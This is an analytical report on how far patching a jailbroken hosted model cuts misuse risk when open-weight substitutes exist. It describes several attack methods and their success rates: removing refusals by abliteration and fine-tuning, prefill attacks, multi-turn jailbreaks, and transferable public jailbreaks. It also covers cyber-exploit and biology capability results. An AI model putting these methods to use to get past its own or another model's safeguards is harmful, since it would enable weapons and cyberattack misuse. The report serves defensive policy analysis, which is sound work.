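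Only one person has to remove a model's refusals, because they can upload the modified model for others to download. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) needed a model that would write harmful text for their experiments in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, so they used a publicly available abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, from which someone else had already removed the refusals. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published in CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal at West Point, discusses abliterated models as a terrorism problem. Jailbreaks still help people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but they help less when a modified copy is available and runs on hardware those people can afford.

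#### Whether a modified model still works

Removing a model's refusals would matter less if it also made the model useless. In *TamperBench*, presented in August 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested for this damage by applying nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the model, some on harmful examples and some on harmless ones, and one altered its internal representations as it ran.

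The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth, so a model that scored 50% before tampering had to score at least 45% afterwards. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

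Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack within this limit. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. These are average ratings, so 0.86 does not mean that the model complied with 86% of requests. The attack that most often scored highest, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, averaged 0.84 across the models. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker would have gained little from the more elaborate method.

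Without the limit on lost ability, the search produced a version of one Qwen model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. That version would readily comply with requests to help with an attack, but its help would probably be poor. With the limit, the tampered models complied and were nearly as capable as before.

Most of the models were small, and a general test could miss the loss of a specialised skill. The researchers also ran a few trials on larger models, using only 64 harmful examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size gave no obvious protection in that range. The largest open-weight models now have trillions of parameters, and fine-tuning them takes far more hardware.

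Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customer service records may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, so it should retest those refusals afterwards.

Some hosted models have a related weakness because companies let customers fine-tune them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) describes how researchers at FAR.AI used fine-tuning to get harmful answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long out of date. But unlike a developer that has already published its weights, a company hosting a model can screen the training data, keep its filters running on the modified model, or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

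### Starting the answer for the model

An attacker can also leave the weights alone and write the first few words of the model's answer. This is called prefilling. It works because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The probability of the next token $y_t$ is

$$P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$ are the tokens already in the answer. Normally the model chooses all of them. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first few and the model continues from there.

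Refusal training often acts mainly on the start of an answer, so a model can refuse almost every direct request and still be easy to jailbreak by prefilling, where the attacker writes the start of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in its first sentence but, once it has begun to comply, has only a 1% chance of stopping at each later sentence. If an attacker supplies a compliant first sentence, the chance that the model writes 20 more without stopping is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Training that raised the chance of stopping at each sentence to 10% would cut this to about 12%.

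Struppek and colleagues tested 23 prefill strategies on 50 open-weight models, mostly with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made five versions of each strategy for each request, and counted an answer as a success only if two judge models both rated it seriously harmful. For most of the large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% to more than 90% of requests. With all the strategies available, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly all of these models. The most resistant, a Qwen reasoning model, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests.

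Trying 115 prefills per request gives an attacker many chances to succeed by luck, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way. Other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, refused far more consistently until the researchers used prefills. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

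Prefills don't always transfer perfectly. Some large reasoning models resisted the generic prefills better, but prefills written for a particular model raised the success rate. Someone who has the weights can keep adjusting the prefill in private, so imperfect transfer is a minor inconvenience.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, eight months after that study, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. On 9 November FAR.AI published *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, its report on the test in which the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% when testers used the same short prefill for every request.

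Moonshot can change its own service to block that text or to stop users from writing any part of the answer. On a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro, the user controls how the answer begins. Moonshot could train a later model to recover when a user writes a bad opening, but that would not change the copies people already have.

#### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an idea of how much time a transferable jailbreak saves. Struppek and colleagues tried three attacks, including the public jailbreak for the previous model. They ran all three through DeepSeek's own online service, which allowed prefilling.

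| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | Parts of the conversation the attacker wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | 100% | 15 minutes | The request |
| Invented authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The request and the standing instructions |
| Prefill | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The request, the standing instructions and the start of the answer |

If nobody had posted the old jailbreak, the researchers could have used the invented authority instead, which would have taken them about half an hour longer. Transfer therefore made little difference to what a patient attacker could obtain from this model. It mattered more to people who would not have known how to develop an attack, since they could copy the public one.

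The researchers tried to keep the required skill low, but they do this work professionally, and a beginner might take much longer. Even so, blocking the public jailbreak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro before release would still have left the model very easy to break.

### Persistence and conversation

Attackers who don't want to run a model themselves can often succeed by talking to it for longer. Chang and colleagues at the technology company Cisco tested eight models and found that attacks succeeded an average of 13% of the time with a single message and 64% of the time over several turns.

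| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The team sent each model 1,024 single-message prompts covering a broad range of threats. In longer conversations, they used strategies such as escalating gradually, adopting a persona or splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Attacks on Gemma 3 1B had the lowest success rate over several turns but a fairly high rate for single messages, so testing only single messages would have given a misleading ranking.

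Chang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to developers' priorities. Meta and Mistral, for example, leave more of the safety work to whoever builds a product on the model. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and ability. Gemma 3 1B, with only a billion parameters, may have lost track of long conversations that a larger model could follow. The team also counted failures such as revealing confidential instructions, so its percentages are not comparable with FAR.AI's results for weapons and cyberattacks.

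Hosted models can be just as vulnerable to long conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on Cisco's follow-up study of 15 proprietary models, where attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, depending on the model. The company hosting the most vulnerable model can still add a filter or close suspicious accounts, but for the models in the table, only whoever runs a particular copy can do this.

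### Hosting companies as a point of control

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so "unpatchable" is too strong a description of them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast puts its weights at 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centres. The weights already use only about half a byte per parameter, which leaves limited room to compress them further without losing quality.

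Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its parameters are active for any one token. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts the active number at 104 billion. Activating only some parameters reduces the computation per token, but the computer still needs all 2.8 trillion available.

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the weights on their own hardware and charge for access. A hosting company can install safety classifiers, keep logs and ban users, just as OpenAI can for its own models. If someone posts a new jailbreak for Kimi K3, hosts can protect their own services within days by adding a suitable filter. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, and customers don't have to download anything.

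This works only if hosts choose to do it, and even if most install good filters, attackers will look for a host that hasn't. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared the model on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with the official weights on another company's service, which had none. Reasoning was turned on in only one of the two setups, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Moonshot's filter, but it does show that unfiltered access was available within weeks of the model's release.

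Developers might use licences to require hosts to run filters and respond to jailbreak reports. Kimi K3's licence already places commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a certain amount, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Safety requirements would give an established company a reason to comply, since it has customers and assets to lose, but they would do little about an anonymous service or a criminal group running its own copy.

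An attacker can also rent chips instead of buying access to a hosted model. Irregular, a security testing company, ran its own copy of Kimi K3, so an organisation with enough money and technical skill can do it. If the job takes 24 chips at $3 an hour each, it costs $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. A ransomware gang could afford that, though it would be expensive for a curious teenager. The rental company might have payment records, but it wouldn't normally see the prompts.

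Hardware is a weaker barrier for smaller models. Many of the models in the tampering study would run on a single good graphics card, and developers keep making models of that size more capable. Hosting companies are therefore most useful as a point of control for the newest and largest models, whose misuse is also likely to be most serious.

#### What a new version can fix

A developer can also fix a jailbreak in its next release. This protects businesses that upgrade and hosts that replace the old model. Attackers keep any abilities they already have, but if the new model is much more capable, better safeguards may limit their access to the additional abilities. Old copies also become less attractive as newer models come out.

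Better refusals in a new model may stop an attacker who only has an old jailbreak prompt, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro was still vulnerable to one. They will do much less against an attacker who fine-tunes the new model. To defend against fine-tuning, the developer has to make tampering difficult or reduce the model's dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights.

### Training a model to resist tampering

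Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. One approach simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model to make the attack less effective. Others disrupt the internal representations a model uses for harmful answers, or try to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm. Developers apply all of these before release, so every copy of the weights is meant to include the protection.

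These defences have had disappointing results. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to three models with about 8 billion parameters, then repeated their search for the strongest attack. On the two models that already had refusal training, four of the defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04. Two others badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet attackers could still raise average harmfulness to at least 0.70. The remaining defence, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

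A version of TAR released by its developers did somewhat better, reducing the worst-case score by 0.12. But it scored about 18% on a general test, compared with 45% for the original model. Some of that drop came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would accept such a loss in a model they want people to use.

The defences did better against weaker attacks. The researchers limited an attacker to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and tuned two of the defences against that attack. One of them cut a Qwen model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every tuned version still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

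A defence like this might help a business that accidentally includes a few harmful examples in its training data. It offers little protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals and can train for as long as they like. The attacker can also try many settings and keep the best result, while the developer has to choose a defence once.

Developers should be cautious about strong results from a defence's own inventors. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while outside teams have broken the best defences in several hundred steps. The inventors may have chosen attacks that their method handles well.

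### Removing dangerous training data

All of those defences try to preserve refusals. Filtering the training data instead aims to make the model less able to help even when it doesn't refuse. If a model was trained without detailed material on making a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal any.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, like screening requests to a hosted model, is easier for biology than for hacking, because a general knowledge of how software works is often enough for a model to find ways to break it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually informative case because the company measured how much difference the missing data made.

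*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed during development that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with more training. The company traced this to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between the initial training on a large body of text and the later fine-tuning, while in reinforcement learning the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

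Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts, using its own unpublished test. The tasks involved recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections turned on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's results for two other open-weight models.

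| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The filtering prevented about a sixth of the 57-percentage-point improvement over K3 that Moonshot would otherwise have made. Most of the remaining improvement presumably came from better general coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

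The effect of filtering may be even smaller against an attacker who keeps trying. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks in three attempts would have about a 43% chance of success per attempt. It would then solve about 94% in five attempts, which is more than the unfiltered version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some would probably defeat the filtered model however often it tried, so this estimate is probably too high. It still suggests that for many targets, an attacker could make up for the missing data by using more computing time.

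Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights more capable of cyberattacks than any existing model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It reasoned that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By Moonshot's own figures, the filtering also kept K3.1 Pro's score on this test below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's, which it would otherwise have exceeded.

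The filtering also has a drawback for defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Defenders have to find the same flaws an attacker would, so a model that is worse at exploiting software is probably also less useful for deciding which flaws are urgent.

The remaining 81% matters more because FAR.AI's prefilled text got harmful answers in every domain, including cyberattacks. Developers therefore can't count on the model's refusals to block the use of any ability that the filtering left behind. Moonshot's cuts also targeted only hacking, not chemistry or biology.

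### Whether attackers can restore what a developer removes

A developer can try to remove an ability by keeping the relevant data out of training, or by training the model normally and then making it "unlearn" the material. Unlearning doesn't require repeating the original training, but it may hide knowledge rather than erase it. Hossain and colleagues cite *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, a 2025 study in which researchers revived supposedly unlearned material by training models further on harmless data. An attacker might therefore recover some of what a model has unlearned without possessing the dangerous material.

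Data filtering should be harder to reverse, because a model that never learned the material has no hidden knowledge to revive. The attacker has to find suitable material and teach it to the model. That is probably a serious obstacle for an amateur in a specialised area of biology, but much less of one for an expert who already has the papers. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so the failures they found in refusal-based defences don't show that filtering would fail too.

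Kimi K3.1 Pro is only a partial test of filtering because it is a further-trained successor to Kimi K3, and Moonshot has described cuts to the later stages of training. If K3 learned about security from its initial training, K3.1 Pro probably inherited that knowledge. A well-funded group also knows from the 90.5% version that security data can improve the same model. To make that improvement, the group would need its own collection of security tasks and enough hardware to train a model with trillions of parameters, which is much harder than running one.

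Nobody has published how much this would cost for K3.1 Pro. A useful experiment would be to give outside researchers the filtered weights and a fixed budget, then measure how quickly they could close the 9.5-point gap. If closing it took $1,000, the filtering would offer almost no protection against professionals. If it took $10 million, few criminal groups would try, especially when they could download a slightly better model from DeepSeek.

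Attackers may not need to retrain the model to replace missing facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro can read up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books, so a user could include technical documents with the request. This would help most when the model lacks information but has the general skill to use it, and less when it lacks practice, for example at recovering from failed exploits during a long attack. Filtering is therefore likely to remain effective longer for abilities that require a lot of practice than for facts that someone can look up.

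### Releasing in stages

Developers can also offer a model on their own service before publishing the weights. During that time they can patch the model, watch for misuse and let outsiders test it. If they find something alarming, they can delay the release or retrain the model first, neither of which is possible once the weights are public.

The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's restrictions were therefore temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have an ongoing registration requirement for organisations that want access to the models most capable of exploiting software. A delay gives defenders time to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers have an unrestricted copy, though it helps less with software that nobody maintains.

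A short delay may achieve very little. Moonshot allowed 11 days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the planned release of its weights. During that time, the British and American institutes tested the model, and NIST, the standards agency that houses the American one, published their finding that its safeguards let it help develop exploits. Forkast reported that the model completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Moonshot published the weights as planned.

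That decision could be defensible if Moonshot thought the model added little to what attackers could already do. But outside testing can improve safety before release only if the developer is prepared to act on the results. A developer could commit in advance to withholding the weights if a model exceeds a set threshold on a dangerous task, and allow enough time to test it properly. It should also test a copy with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, since attackers will be able to make one. Refusal rates from the normal model measure only how the released weights behave for ordinary users.

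## What share of the risk a patch removes

No published study appears to have measured how much misuse risk a patch removes when blocked attackers can turn to other models. Companies can test how often a jailbreak works on their own model before and after a fix, but they usually can't see what people do once they are blocked, which may matter just as much. A simple mathematical model shows how the risk removed depends on both. Its numbers are illustrative, though there is some evidence for the inputs.

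### A simple model

Consider an attacker who tries a hosted model first and may turn to a substitute if the hosted model's safeguards hold. The calculation needs five quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that the attacker jailbreaks the hosted model before the patch.
- $q$ is the same chance after the patch.
- $H$ is the expected harm if that jailbreak works.
- $h$ is the expected harm if the attacker gets help from the best substitute instead.
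- $s$ is the chance that a blocked attacker switches to the substitute and gets it to comply.

Before the patch, the expected harm per attacker is

$$pH + (1-p)sh.$$

The first part comes from attackers who jailbreak the hosted model, and the second from those who fail and go elsewhere. After the patch, the expected harm is $qH + (1-q)sh$. Subtracting one from the other gives the drop in risk:

$$(p-q)(H-sh).$$

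The patch stops a fraction $p-q$ of attackers. Each of them would have caused harm $H$ but now causes $sh$ on average, so the patch prevents only $H-sh$ for each attacker it stops.

In the table, the patch cuts the chance of a jailbreak from 50% to 5%, and $H$ is 100.

| Best substitute | $h$ | $s$ | Risk before | Risk after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker | 5 | 0.5 | 51.3 | 7.4 | 86% |
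| Moderately capable | 40 | 0.5 | 60.0 | 24.0 | 60% |
| Equally capable and easy to use | 100 | 0.9 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 5% |

The company could truthfully report the same 90% fall in successful jailbreaks in every row. The patch could remove at most 90% of the risk, and only if substitutes were worthless.

With these values of $p$ and $q$, the share of the risk removed depends only on the ratio $r = sh/H$. It equals $0.9(1-r)/(1+r)$, which falls quickly at first as $r$ rises. When $r$ is one third, the substitute is still clearly worse than the hosted model, but the patch removes only 45% of the risk, half of its maximum.

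### How transfer changes the result

Transfer can raise $p$, because attackers can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and use it on the hosted one. A higher $p$ increases both the risk and the amount of it the patch removes. If $p$ were 0.9 in the middle row, the patch would remove 74% of a larger risk.

Transfer can also raise $q$. If a patch blocks only the known prompt, an attacker can rework the jailbreak on models they run themselves and then try the new version on the patched model. In the middle row, raising $q$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cuts the share of risk the patch removes from 60% to 40%.

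Finally, transfer raises $s$ when the jailbreak the company just blocked still works on the substitute. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share of risk the patch removes to 42%.

This last effect may be small for open-weight models, because attackers have many other ways to make them comply. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. If an attacker already has a 95% chance of getting a model to comply, a jailbreak that transfers perfectly can add only five percentage points. In that case, $s$ depends mostly on whether the attacker bothers to switch.

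#### When the substitute is another hosted model

The best substitute for a patched model may be another company's hosted model that is slightly weaker but has poorer safeguards. FAR.AI's testers found universal jailbreaks for two leading hosted models for a few hundred dollars or less each, while two others resisted everything they tried. Transfer matters more here because attackers can't retrain a hosted model, but the second company can also patch its model.

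Suppose an attacker blocked by company A tries company B's model next. The attacker has a 60% chance of getting help from B, or 10% once B has patched, and that help leads to harm of 80. An attacker who fails with B has a 50% chance of switching to an open-weight model and getting its help, which leads to harm of 40. The values for A are the same as before.

| Who patches | Remaining risk | Share removed |
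|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 78.0 | 0% |
| Only B | 63.0 | 19% |
| Only A | 58.2 | 25% |
| Both | 29.7 | 62% |

The two patches together remove more risk than the sum of what each removes alone, because attackers blocked on one company's model can't switch to the other's. This is a good reason for companies to share jailbreak reports. Even so, more than half of the remaining risk comes from the open-weight model, which neither company can patch. If that model became as capable as B's, the two patches would remove much less.

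### How good the substitutes are at hacking

The best evidence on $h$ comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 included ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The testers turned off the filters around the American models, so those models' scores approximate what they could do if jailbroken, provided that the jailbreak doesn't reduce their abilities.

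*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. If harm were proportional to this score, $h$ would be 42, close to the middle row above. But UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, so it is no use to an attacker who needs that stage. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

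The table turns four results from the assessment into values of $h$, with $H$ at 100 and $s$ at 0.5.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading hosted models | Implied $h$ | Share a patch removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits that run the attacker's code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 | 90% |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 (best model) | 14 | 78% |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 42 | 59% |
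| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 60 | 49% |

The share ranges from 49% to 90% for the same two sets of models, depending on what the attacker needs. The last row better fits an attacker who can profit from getting halfway into a network, and the first row better fits one who has to take over a well-maintained browser. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it may be a poor guide to either model's success against a real company.

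#### GLM-5.3

These figures were soon out of date. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Compared with the July average for the top American models, that score raises $h$ to 71 and cuts the share of risk removed to 43%. Hosted models have also improved since July, so the true gap is probably wider than this comparison implies.

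On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. An attacker who needed only this skill would lose nothing by switching. If $h$ equals $H$, the patch would remove 30% of the risk, entirely because half of the blocked attackers don't successfully switch.

The difference is larger for long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular. That was the firm's best recorded result for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading models.

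For some valuable targets, however, the gap may no longer matter. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Visiting a malicious website was enough to let the attacker read files on a person's computer. A hosted model might build such attacks faster or more cheaply, but they would do the victim no more harm.

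Fasano and colleagues likewise conclude that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic first saw in its Claude Mythos Preview in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in portraying an unrestricted rival as dangerous. The Firefox experiment independently supports their main technical claim.

#### What a lag of several months means

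Researchers often express the capability gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the best hosted models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months in May 2026. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute's first public analysis of the lag, found four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for models from January to September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared one open-weight model with earlier hosted ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which is about GLM-5.3, gives the most recent estimate.

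| Source | Date | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's series suggests the lag is shrinking, but Barry's later estimate is at the long end of AISI's range. The two groups used different tests, so the difference isn't good evidence that the lag grew again.

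A lag also can't be converted directly into $h$, because the best hosted models improve unevenly. If they barely improve for six months, a model six months behind is nearly as useful to an attacker. But a model only two months behind may lack a big advance that hosted models made in a single month. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that how well GLM-5.2 matched models from February did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

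AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a capable attacker could.

### How much a jailbreak adds in biology

Older published comparisons in biology suggest a smaller gap. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it assessed whether the release would make open-weight models more dangerous as a group. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. In a separate study of deliberately misused versions, OpenAI concluded that the release "may marginally increase biological capabilities" compared with other open-weight models.

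gpt-oss-120b also came close to OpenAI's best model on at least one test. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. If this test measured harm, $h$ would be almost equal to $H$. All of these models are well out of date, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its newer results on hacking.

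Answering questions about laboratory work also differs from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, found their own methods and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. About half could use the internet without AI models. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Because the classifiers were off, the trial gives a rough idea of what a jailbreak of those models could have added.

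Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group, who didn't have AI. So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each of 21 steps.

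The models were less helpful for assembling DNA, where they often proposed incorrect sequences and materials. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical analysis that they designed after the trial. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

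#### The internet as a substitute

The best substitute in the formula can be the internet rather than another AI model. Every blocked attacker can still use the internet, so $s$ is 1. If harm is proportional to success on a typical task and AI multiplies success by 1.4, $h$ is about 70 when $H$ is 100. The patch then removes about 16% of the risk, even if no other AI model exists. If AI multiplies success by 2.6, the top of the plausible range, the patch removes 40%.

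These percentages probably understate what a patch on a current model would achieve. The trial used models from mid-2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Laboratory success also isn't the same as harm. But the calculation shows why benchmark scores alone can't determine the value of a patch in biology. Two models might both score near expert level and still add little for a novice who can't keep cells alive.

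The trial didn't include a group with an open-weight model, so it couldn't compare a jailbroken hosted model with its substitute. Adding one would be expensive because, by a standard calculation, a trial would need over 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5% to 10%. Easier tasks would require fewer participants because more people would finish them, but they would be less like the work of making a weapon.

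This much uncertainty is a reason for caution when the possible harm is very large. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

### Whether blocked attackers switch

There is much less evidence on $s$, because a company's records of an attacker end when the attacker leaves. It can report that it blocked a jailbreak or closed an account, but not whether the person gave up or downloaded another model.

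Known cases suggest that organised groups would switch models. Boko Haram has trained members in jailbreaking, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in hacking. A group that trains its members to get round safeguards is motivated to try a second model and can pass on what it learns. Some former Boko Haram members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

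The same cases are also evidence that some attackers stay with guarded models. These groups jailbroke a model even though free versions of other models were available with the refusals already removed. They may have preferred a more capable model, found a phone app easier to use, or not known about the alternatives.

Attackers have a financial reason to switch models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A blocked attacker could therefore try an open-weight model for very little money, and refusals would do little to stop them.

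Another reason is privacy, since criminals who want to avoid a company's logs may start with a model they run on their own systems, even if a hosted one is better. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that AI agents run this way could help criminals at many stages of an attack, from breaking into a network to spreading across it.

The formula leaves these people out, since it assumes everyone tries the hosted model first. If 30% of attackers in the middle row went straight to the open-weight model and always got its help, the patch would remove 47% of the total risk instead of 60%. This group will probably grow as open-weight models improve, and patches to hosted models don't reduce the risk it poses.

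#### An analogy with ordinary crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime fell even in places or ways that the measure didn't target. If AI misuse worked like this, $s$ would often be low.

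Steering locks on cars are an older case that matches open weights more closely. Britain began requiring them on new cars in 1971, and *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) describes how thieves moved to older cars without them. West Germany had required locks on old cars as well as new ones, and thefts fell sharply. Patching a hosted model is more like the British policy, because unprotected models remain available.

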